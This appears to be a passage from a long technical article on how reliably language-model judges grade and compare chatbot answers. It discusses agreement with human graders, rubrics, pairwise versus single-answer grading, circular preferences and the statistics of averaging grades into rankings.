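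On the learners' essays, however, people matched each other 51% of the time, while the three models matched the human grade only 14 to 30% of the time. Rounding may account for some of this, because nearly half of the average human grades fell exactly halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up, which makes any judge look harsher. But the models graded lower than people on six of the seven sets with graded scales, and on all seven they agreed with each other more than with the human grades. Inconsistent human raters alone would not make every model err in the same direction.

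Exact matches can also be misleading. On a set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same grade matched the human grade 60% of the time, compared with 39 to 55% for the three models, even though a constant grade can't distinguish better replies from worse ones.

For MT-Bench itself, Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students grade 25 items. The average of the twelve students' grades had a reliability of 0.90, measured by the ICC, and the average of the six models' grades had a reliability of 0.63. These figures describe panels of different sizes. The reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters depends on the reliability $R_1$ of a single rater:

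$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Solving for $R_1$ gives about 0.43 for one student and 0.22 for one model. A single person's grade on MT-Bench is therefore also fairly unreliable, though about twice as reliable as a single model's. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-7B, graded without a reasoning stage, so current reasoning models may do better.

The ICC between the students' average and the models' average was between 0.47 and 0.57, depending on the scale. On the 0–10 scale, the two averages differed by only 0.8 points on a typical item. The ICC can be low even when the averages are this close because, like a correlation, it is lower when most answers deserve similar grades.

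Inconsistent human grades also limit how well any correction can work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges with two rounds of human grading and found that on some criteria the two rounds would require different corrections.

### Reference answers and rubrics

MT-Bench's prompt doesn't describe what each grade means, so clearer instructions are an obvious remedy. Lin tested which parts of a marking scheme help, using twelve of the exam questions. The ICC between judges was 0.880 with the complete scheme and 0.888 without the detailed criteria. Removing the official answer as well reduced it to 0.628 and raised the grades by 7 percentage points on average. The judges apparently relied on the official answer and hardly needed the criteria.

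When judges had marking schemes, the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in grades in Lin's experiment, compared with 16.7% for Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays. Both studies used recent models, but an essay has no answer key. Lin had no human graders, so high agreement between the judges doesn't prove that their grades were right. The judges gave blank answers zero every time and official answers 99% of full marks on average, which shows that they graded correctly at the two ends of the scale but not whether they did so in the middle.

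Splitting a grade into yes-or-no questions can also help. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B judged whether solutions met 664 specific criteria and agreed with human annotators on 89.3%, a kappa of 0.76. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using any human grades increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with people.

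Even a reference answer and a step-by-step rubric don't guarantee accurate grades. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave both to four models and had them mark 224 real solutions by high-school students.

| Marker | Same mark as the expert | Off by two or more points |
|---|---|---|
| Second human marker (50 solutions) | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
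| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A two-point error typically means the judge missed an important step or gave credit for one that wasn't there. In 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was off by that much, the disagreement was over how serious a mistake in the answer was, and the judge often gave partial credit that the rubric didn't allow. In another 20, it overlooked logical gaps that people penalized. These grades were mostly too generous, unlike the harsh essay grades. The second human marker used the same rubric and was never off by more than one point, so an ambiguous rubric isn't a good explanation.

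The same judges did better on solutions written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro's exact matches rose from 37.7% to 67.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 33.9% to 51.6%. This may partly explain why grading went so smoothly in Lin's experiment, where models had written all the answers. The results for students therefore probably overstate the errors to expect on benchmarks like MT-Bench. Still, GPT-5.2 was off by two or more points on 27% of the model-written solutions.

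### Stronger judges and new versions

Stronger judges are usually better at telling good answers from bad ones, and their grades tend to depend less on the scale. Kim and colleagues tested the first using mathematics and science questions with known answers, and the second by counting how many grades moved by more than 10 points out of 100 when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48.

| Judge | Discrimination (AUROC) | Grades that moved by more than 10 points |
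|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.900 | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% |

Llama-3.1-70B separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but nearly all of its grades changed when the grading scale changed. The newest models in the table also separate right answers from wrong ones well, and their grades are much steadier, so the extreme instability of the older open models is no longer typical.

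Using more capable models has done less to bring grades closer to human ones. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three inexpensive models with more expensive ones from the same companies, the new judges repeated many of the same errors. Specialized training may help more. Decider, a Perplexity model trained to choose between fixed options, matched the human grade on 51% of the ratings of the learners' essays, as often as people matched each other.

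A new version of a judge can be further from human grades than the old one. On the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, which was already 56 points below the human average. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by contrast, graded 125 points higher than Nova Lite, which brought it to only 23 points below the human average. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' grades would have dropped sharply even if their writing hadn't changed.

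## Comparing two answers and grading each alone

When the same model judge has both compared two answers and graded each one alone, its comparisons have usually agreed with people more often than its grades, as many researchers expect. Most of this advantage comes from pairs in which both answers received the same grade, and in some studies grading does just as well. Style also influences judges more when they compare answers than when they grade each one alone.

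### Why comparing might be easier

To grade an answer alone, a judge needs a fixed standard, and MT-Bench's prompt doesn't supply one. If the judge is lenient in one call and strict in the next, it gives two equally good answers different grades. In a comparison, the judge reads both answers in the same call, so it can measure each against the other and is equally lenient or strict with both.

Suppose the grade of answer A is $q_A + s_A$, where $q_A$ is the quality the judge perceives and $s_A$ is its leniency in that call. The difference between the grades of A and B is then

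$$(q_A - q_B) + (s_A - s_B)$$

When a judge compares two answers in one call, its leniency is the same for both, so $s_A$ and $s_B$ cancel, but they don't cancel when it grades each answer in a separate call. If leniency varies independently between calls with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference $s_A - s_B$ has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. B would then get the higher grade about a quarter of the time even when A is really half a point better.

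Grades are also coarse. If the judge uses only whole numbers, answers worth 7.6 and 8.4 both get an 8, even though a direct comparison could detect the difference.

This argument is weaker in some cases than in others. A reference answer can supply the missing standard, as it did in Lin's experiment with exam questions. Two answers to the same question are also better standards for each other than, say, two research papers on different subjects. Breaking a tie helps only if there is a real difference that the judge can see.

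### GPT-4 in both formats

Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's grades into verdicts and measured how often those verdicts agreed with people's. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the agreement rates and vote counts.

| Votes | Format | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Same winner | Opposite winners | At least one named no winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | Comparison | 66% | 85% | 54% | 10% | 36% |
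| MT-Bench, first turn | Grading | 60% | 85% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Comparison | 66% | 85% | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Grading | 59% | 84% | 51% | 10% | 40% |
| Chatbot Arena | Comparison | 64% | 87% | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| Chatbot Arena | Grading | 60% | 85% | 50% | 9% | 41% |

On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 6 percentage points more often when it compared two answers than when it graded each alone, counting ties. With ties excluded, agreement was the same in both formats. About 5 of the 6 points come from cases where GPT-4 and the person picked the same winner, which happened less often with grades. They rarely picked opposite winners, and about equally often in both formats. So grading seldom made GPT-4 choose the wrong answer, but GPT-4 more often gave both answers the same grade.

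Many tied grades are a problem when a system has to use them to pick one answer, but they are acceptable to someone who only wants an average score for each chatbot.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and four answers to each, all from Llama models. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100.

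GPT-5 could have used 101 different grades but used only about 20. As a result, 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% in the reference scores Landesberg used. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest grade, so the final choice was partly random.

The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which looks reasonable. But much of it came from differences between prompts, since on some prompts all four answers were poor and both sets of scores were low. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Landesberg measured the practical benefit as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

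$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's picks} - \text{random picks}}{\text{best possible picks} - \text{random picks}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. Selecting answers by GPT-5's grades gave a recovery of 21.0%. It found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with a tie as one of the options.

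| | Grading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with each tie counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's grades tied but the reference scores differed. When it compared the two answers directly, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip, so it could evidently detect many differences that its grades didn't record. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. These ties made up 59.8% of all pairs, so improving from 50% to 78.5% on them adds about 17 points to the overall agreement, which is most of the 20-point gain.

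The recovery figures for the pairs are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg also used the reference scores that came with the dataset and did not rebuild them from human votes, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether judges agree with people than about information lost in the grades.

Asking for finer grades is unlikely to help, since GPT-5 already left most of its scale unused. In a trial with 500 prompts, averaging five grades of each answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the ties were broken in favor of the wrong answer.

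Landesberg also found a case where comparison did worse than grading. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% when it picked the best of four answers by comparing all six pairs, and 26.2% when it used grades. GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparison and 79.8% with grades. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests were small, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's recovery with grades was so far above the 21.0% in the main experiment that the two results are hard to compare. Still, an advantage on single pairs doesn't guarantee a better choice among four answers.

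### A preregistered test

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, set the hypotheses and analysis in advance and used a task with a known score. Two Gemini models read 2,046 descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. They graded each attempt from 0 to 10, compared pairs of attempts in both orders, and ranked groups of them. Yu checked how often each method picked the attempt with the higher simulator score, counting ties as half.

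| Judge | Grading | Comparing two | Ranking a group | Pairs with tied grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

On pairs the judges saw in both formats, comparing was more accurate than grading by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite and 9.9 points for Flash, the stronger model. Flash was better than Flash-Lite at ranking but worse at grading. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, which together made up nearly half of its grades.

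Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the format mattered most for weak judges. But they ranked whole chatbots, and an average over hundreds of questions can separate two chatbots even if many of their answers tie. In Yu's test, every tie counted against the judge. Two judges are also too few to show that the gap generally grows with ability.

When two attempts had nearly the same score, accuracy was close to chance in every format. Some of the other errors arguably came from the simulator's scoring, which gave no landing bonus to craft standing still on the pad with their engines firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention this condition.

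### Where grading does as well

The clearest evidence that comparison is not generally better than grading comes from peer review. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. The model graded each paper from 1 to 10 and, in a separate condition, compared papers in pairs. The researchers turned the comparisons into Elo ratings. The grades had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the human reviewers' average scores, and the Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.41.

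Comparison still seemed much more useful for deciding which papers to accept. With a threshold of 6, the grades rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66.4%. The grades rejected so few because 97% of them were between 6 and 8. Elo ratings have no natural scale, so Huang and Zhou had stretched them to run from 1 to 10, which moved many below the threshold.

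Huang and Zhou repeated the analysis on all 11,513 scored submissions, this time separating how each method ranked the papers from how high or low its scores were. They gave each method its own threshold, set to reject the correct share of papers, 59.5%. Cohen's kappa for the grades rose from 0.004 to 0.112, compared with 0.079 for Elo. Grading also needed only 24% as many calls as Elo. On the smaller sample, they gave both methods the same number of calls by averaging five grades per paper, and the correlation for grades rose to 0.48.

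Neither method was good enough to use alone for decisions, and rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than either. Because 87 of the 232 papers tied for the highest grade, the grades couldn't have been used to pick a top 20, and a new threshold wouldn't separate the tied papers. But the comparisons didn't produce a better overall order, perhaps because a paper on one subject is a poor standard for judging a paper on another.

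A strong model's grades can also nearly match a weaker model's comparisons. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open models estimate the difficulty of questions in two medical licensing exams. Comparing questions worked better than rating them individually. Combined with other signals, the comparisons reached rank correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 with the actual difficulty, while Claude Opus 5 reached 0.443 and 0.488 by rating each question once.

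### Style has more influence in comparisons

When a judge sees two answers side by side, the most noticeable difference may be one it should ignore. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote MT-Bench answers that a judge had rejected, making them sound more assertive, sophisticated or flattering without changing the facts. The judge then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing two answers, but only 9% when grading each alone. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models, and the two large ones were no more resistant than the two small ones.

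Because grades tie so often, part of this stability could be insensitivity, but a second experiment makes that less likely. Tripathi and colleagues asked the judges only whether answers followed certain formatting instructions, and used pairs in which both answers followed all of them, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges' grades tied in 85 to 93% of cases, but their comparisons tied in only 2 to 7%. When one answer broke an instruction and had an assertive tone, comparisons became much less accurate while grades stayed about as accurate as before, so the grades still reflected the broken instruction.

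This gives ties a different meaning than in Landesberg's experiment, where they mostly hid real differences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a case that could fit either meaning. The average grades for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 when GPT-4o-mini graded them and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In direct comparisons, both models still chose winners, but they often chose differently when they repeated the same comparison. A verdict that changes on repetition is poor evidence of a real difference, even if the judge never declares a tie.

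*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on ordinary and adversarial pairs. For the ordinary pairs, it used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench. The 319 adversarial pairs came from the LLMBar benchmark, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it.

| Judge | MT-Bench, grading | MT-Bench, comparison | Adversarial, grading | Adversarial, comparison |
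|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Comparison was more accurate than grading for every judge on MT-Bench and less accurate for every judge on the adversarial pairs, though GPT-4o's gap on those pairs was small. The two tests also calculated grades differently. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the judges' ordinary grades, which can tie. On the adversarial pairs, they averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which almost never produces a tie. Some of the improvement in grading may therefore come from the finer scale.

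Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. They therefore tried having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, the same as with grading, but lowered it on MT-Bench from 67% to 64%.

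### Circular preferences

A judge has circular preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Grades can't produce this, because if A's grade is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that the same is true of any method that first reduces each answer to one number. Without ties, three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are circular, so a judge that chose each winner at random would have circular preferences 25% of the time.

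Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge comparing three chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval's instructions had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots clearly differed in ability and 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5's were circular on 21 to 23%, not much better than coin flips. Position bias was a major cause. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5's three preferences changed when the answers swapped places.

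Few circular preferences remain once researchers discard verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), at most 1.7% of the remaining sets of three were circular. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average rates of 0.8 to 4.1% for four judges of summaries. Most documents produced no circular preferences, and a few produced many. Newer judges don't always produce fewer. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

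Some studies also count a milder pattern. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, treats verdicts as inconsistent if the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. Such verdicts can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small recent models compare school texts and student essays. They found no full circles, but the milder pattern appeared in 4 to 29% of sets of three.

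Inconsistent comparisons can still produce a decent ranking. When Brocai and Becker swapped the order of two school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict only 22% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 78% of the time. Yet the rankings from their comparisons correlated about equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Most of the changed verdicts concerned texts of similar difficulty, where an error moves the ranking little. A judge's consistency on texts of very different difficulty predicted the quality of its ranking much better than its overall consistency did.

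Xu and colleagues found no circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in the overall results of 20 chatbots when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders. The win rates were less consistent. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, which had 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have had 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 72%. These inconsistencies can change the ranking when every chatbot is compared with only one baseline. On average, only 61% of the chatbots kept the same place when the baseline changed. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised Kendall's tau with the Arena ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, equivalent to having four more of the 190 pairs in the same order as the Arena.

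### The number of comparisons

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots, but most of the comparisons are unnecessary. Xu and colleagues designed a tournament in which each new chatbot faces opponents close to its current estimated strength, as in a chess tournament. The number of opponents it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of chatbots, so a chatbot joining a leaderboard of 30 needs about 5 opponents instead of 29. The resulting rankings matched the Arena almost as well as those from a full set of comparisons. The tournament still requires more judgments than grading each answer alone, especially if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

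### What the format doesn't change

On ordinary answers, a judge largely prefers the same ones in both formats. Zheng and colleagues checked 1,138 first-turn cases. GPT-4's grades and comparisons both produced a winner in 662 of them, and it was the same winner in 97% of those. In about two thirds of the other cases, only one format produced a winner. So when GPT-4 disagreed with people about the winner, it usually did so in both formats. Asking it to compare instead of grade won't help much if it can't recognize a wrong proof or likes a style that people don't.

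A better judge can make more difference than a different format. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found that using Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades to pick the best of four answers achieved 23.8% of the possible improvement, while using GPT-5.2's grades achieved 69.4%.

Comparison also can't replace grades for deciding whether an answer is good enough. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, one of them can still win the comparison. A developer who wants to block such answers needs a fixed standard, and has to check how the judge applies it against human decisions.

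## How averaging turns poor grades into a good ranking

A judge can rank chatbots correctly even if most of its grades are wrong, because a ranking depends only on the differences between the chatbots' averages. Random errors mostly cancel out when researchers average many grades, and errors that affect every chatbot equally don't change the order. With enough questions, the ranking is wrong only if the judge favours particular chatbots by more than the real differences between them.

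### The parts of a grade

Suppose a judge grades chatbot $m$'s answer to question $i$. The grade has four parts:

$$g_{mi} = q_{mi} + c + b_m + e_{mi}$$

Here $q_{mi}$ is the answer's true quality, which could mean the average grade a large group of people would give it. The common shift $c$ is how generous or harsh the judge is overall, and is the same for every chatbot. The lean $b_m$ is the judge's bias for or against chatbot $m$, perhaps because of its style. The random error $e_{mi}$ varies from answer to answer and has an average of zero.

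Averaging over the questions and subtracting chatbot Q's average from chatbot P's gives

$$\bar g_P - \bar g_Q = (\bar q_P - \bar q_Q) + (b_P - b_Q) + (\bar e_P - \bar e_Q)$$

The common shift has dropped out. The argument for trusting the ranking is then:

1. The order of two chatbots depends only on the difference between their average grades.
2. The common shift cancels in that difference, however large it is.
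3. If the random errors are independent, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of grades.
4. The difference between the judge's leans is smaller than the difference in true quality.
5. Therefore, with enough questions, the judge puts the two chatbots in the right order.

By simple arithmetic, averaging cancels most of a judge's errors if they are independent and the judge leans only slightly toward either chatbot. Either assumption can be false for a particular judge and pair of chatbots.

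The shift can also vary between questions without affecting the ranking. If a judge is strict on mathematics and lenient on roleplay, every chatbot loses the same amount on mathematics and gains the same amount on roleplay, provided they all answer the same questions and have the same judge. A score from GPT-4 in 2023 and one from a newer model today contain different shifts, so the gap between them partly reflects the difference between the judges.

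### MT-Bench with a random error of two points

Suppose the random error in each of GPT-4's grades has a standard deviation of 2 points. On a scale of 1 to 10 that is a poor judge, since about a third of its grades would be off by more than 2 points. The standard error of an average over MT-Bench's 160 grades is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{160}} \approx 0.16$$

If GPT-4 makes the same error on both turns of a question, there are only 80 independent errors, and the standard error is $2/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.22. The difference between two chatbots' averages includes the errors of both, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.22 if the errors on the two turns are independent and 0.32 if they are the same.

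GPT-4's lead of 1.05 points over GPT-3.5 in June 2023 is 3.3 to 4.7 standard errors. If that is the true gap, random error would reverse the order less than once in 2,000 attempts. GPT-3.5's lead over Claude-v1 was 0.04 points, less than a fifth of a standard error. If GPT-3.5 were truly 0.04 points better, random error would still put Claude-v1 ahead 43 to 45% of the time. Arena voters preferred Claude-v1, and the MT-Bench scores are very weak evidence against that preference. Each chatbot would need about 20,000 independently graded answers, 125 times as many as MT-Bench has, for a gap of 0.04 points to be twice its standard error.

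The same judge would be unreliable on single questions. Even if GPT-4's answer were always 1.05 points better than GPT-3.5's, the judge would grade it lower about 36% of the time.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements to compare with the assumed error. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each MT-Bench question ten times, and the same five models graded all the answers. The variances it reports imply a random error of 0.12 to 0.20 points in one chatbot's average, with one answer per question and one judge. This includes variation between questions and between a chatbot's repeated answers. Grading alone contributes only 0.08 to 0.14 points, so the assumed error of 2 points per grade is probably too high for these judges.

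### When errors are not independent

Even a slight correlation between errors limits what averaging can do. If each of $n$ grades has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and a correlation of $\rho = 0.01$ between grading errors, the standard error over 160 grades rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Adding questions helps less and less, because the standard error can't fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.2 points here. Correlated errors bias the comparison if they affect all of one chatbot's answers but not its rival's, and cancel if they affect both chatbots equally.

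### How large the common shift can be

Judges often differ from one another much more than their own grades vary at random. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges score the same outputs from 0 to 1. The scores differed two to four times as much between judges as one judge's scores varied between runs. For faithfulness, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823, and the difference was similar from sample to sample.

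Zhu and colleagues found larger shifts on MindEval, a benchmark in which chatbots hold ten-turn mental-health support sessions with a simulated patient. The table shows the average scores, from 1 to 5, that four of their judges gave to five chatbots.

| Chatbot | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
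| GPT-5.2 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.49 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.29 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.38 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 1.74 |

Four of the five judges put the chatbots in the same order. The average grades Llama gave are 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than those GPT-5.2 gave, but most of that difference is the same for every chatbot, and the rest is too small to change the order. The fifth judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, produced a different order, with GPT-5.2 first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 third.

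On MT-Bench, by contrast, the five judges favoured particular models strongly enough that they put three different chatbots first. Zhu and colleagues calculate that when a single judge grades one answer per question, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a chatbot's MT-Bench average. That figure applies to a score read by itself. It overstates the problem for a ranking, because the part of a judge's harshness or leniency that affects all chatbots equally doesn't change their order.

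### Averaging over judges

Adding judges can reduce the bias in the average grade if they are biased in different directions, but adding questions doesn't. Having every judge grade every answer is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each grades an equal share of every chatbot's answers. They tested this on MT-Bench with five grades per question. When one randomly chosen judge gave all the grades, the top chatbot differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials, and Kendall's tau with the panel's ranking averaged 0.66. Rotating the five judges reduced disagreement over the top chatbot to 20% of trials and raised the average tau to 0.96, with the same number of calls.

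The standard in this test was the panel's average, so the test would not detect a preference that all five judges share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives a reason to expect shared errors. It compared 32 judges with human labels on three tests of reasoning about short texts. All 32 contradicted the human label on 38 items in one test, 8 in another and 4 in the last. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item per test. A majority vote beat the best single judge on only one of the tests. Some items may be harder for every judge, so the shared errors don't prove a shared bias. Either way, the extra judges add less information than their number suggests.

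Errors that judges share on a question don't necessarily damage a ranking. If a hard question leads every judge to underrate all the chatbots equally, the error cancels when the chatbots are compared. But if every judge prefers confident wrong answers, and one chatbot gives them more often, the ranking will be biased in its favor, and adding questions or judges won't remove that bias.

### The same argument for comparisons

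Pairwise comparisons allow a similar calculation. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in a share $w$ of comparisons, with no ties. The judge reproduces a single person's vote with probability $a$ and makes its errors at random. In the judge's verdicts, A wins when a person voted for A and the judge agreed, or when a person voted for B and the judge erred. A's win rate with the judge is therefore

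$$aw + (1-a)(1-w) = 0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5)$$

If $a$ is above 0.5, the better chatbot still wins more than half of the judge's verdicts, but its lead over 50% is multiplied by $2a-1$. With $a = 0.66$ and $w = 0.60$, A wins 53.2% of the verdicts instead of 60%, which reduces its Elo lead from 70 points to 22.

An $a$ of 0.66 is slightly lower than the 70% agreement that GPT-4 reached on evenly matched chatbots, excluding ties. GPT-4's overall agreement on MT-Bench was also 66%, but that figure included ties, so it measures something different from $a$.

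The smaller lead is also harder to detect. A win rate of $v$ is two standard errors above one half when the number of comparisons is

$$n = \frac{4v(1-v)}{(v-0.5)^2}$$

This table shows the result when people prefer A 60% of the time.

| Judge's accuracy on single votes | A's win rate with the judge | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | 96 |
| 85% | 57.0% | 200 |
| 75% | 55.0% | 396 |
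| 66% | 53.2% | 973 |
| 55% | 51.0% | 9,996 |

A judge with 66% accuracy needs about ten times as many comparisons as human voters would. That is more than the 500 prompts in the original Arena-Hard, but running the judge is still far cheaper than collecting votes.

The model underestimates the judge if the judge agrees with the majority more often than a single voter does, because the model counts every disagreement with a vote as the judge's error.

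Suppose instead that each voter independently picks the more popular answer 78% of the time, as in the earlier calculation of the limit on agreement. Two voters then agree on 66% of comparisons. If people prefer A in 60% of their votes, A's answer must be the more popular one on about 68% of the questions. A judge that also picks the popular answer 78% of the time agrees with a single voter 66% of the time, as before, but now gives A a win rate of 60% instead of 53.2%. It therefore needs no more comparisons than people do. A judge that always picked the popular answer would give A a win rate of 68%, which exaggerates A's lead compared with the human vote.

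An agreement rate of 66% therefore doesn't determine how much the judge shrinks the lead, if at all. LMSYS reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which fits the favourable model better. Developers can try to tell the two models apart by splitting the human votes by winner. The judge agrees with 66% of the votes for either chatbot in the pessimistic model, but with 72% of the votes for A and 57% of the votes for B in the favourable one. However, a judge biased towards A would produce a similar pattern, so the test isn't conclusive without several votes per comparison.

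### Robinson's warning about group averages

Two measures can have very different correlations across groups and across individuals. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed this with data on race and illiteracy from the 1930 United States census. The percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946 across the nine census regions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individual people, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

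A correlation can also change sign when individuals are grouped. Foreign-born people were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than native-born people, with a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. Across regions the correlation was −0.619, meaning that regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Regional percentages show how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, so many different individual correlations are compatible with the same regional figures.

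Robinson gives an equation that connects the two levels. Rearranged and applied to grades, with equal numbers of answers per chatbot, it is

$$r = \eta_J \eta_H\, r_{\text{models}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_J^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_H^2}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the judge's and people's grades over all the answers, $r_{\text{models}}$ is the correlation between their average grades for each chatbot, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the typical correlation between their grades for one chatbot's answers. The quantities $\eta_J^2$ and $\eta_H^2$ are the shares of the variation in the judge's and people's grades, respectively, that come from differences between chatbots.

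Suppose those shares are both 10%, because each chatbot gives some good answers and some bad ones. If the correlation is 0.97 between averages and 0.30 within each chatbot's answers, the correlation over all answers is $0.1 \times 0.97 + 0.9 \times 0.30$, or 0.37. So the correlation can be almost perfect on a leaderboard but weak on individual answers. The leaderboard correlation may be high partly because the chatbots cover a wide range of ability.

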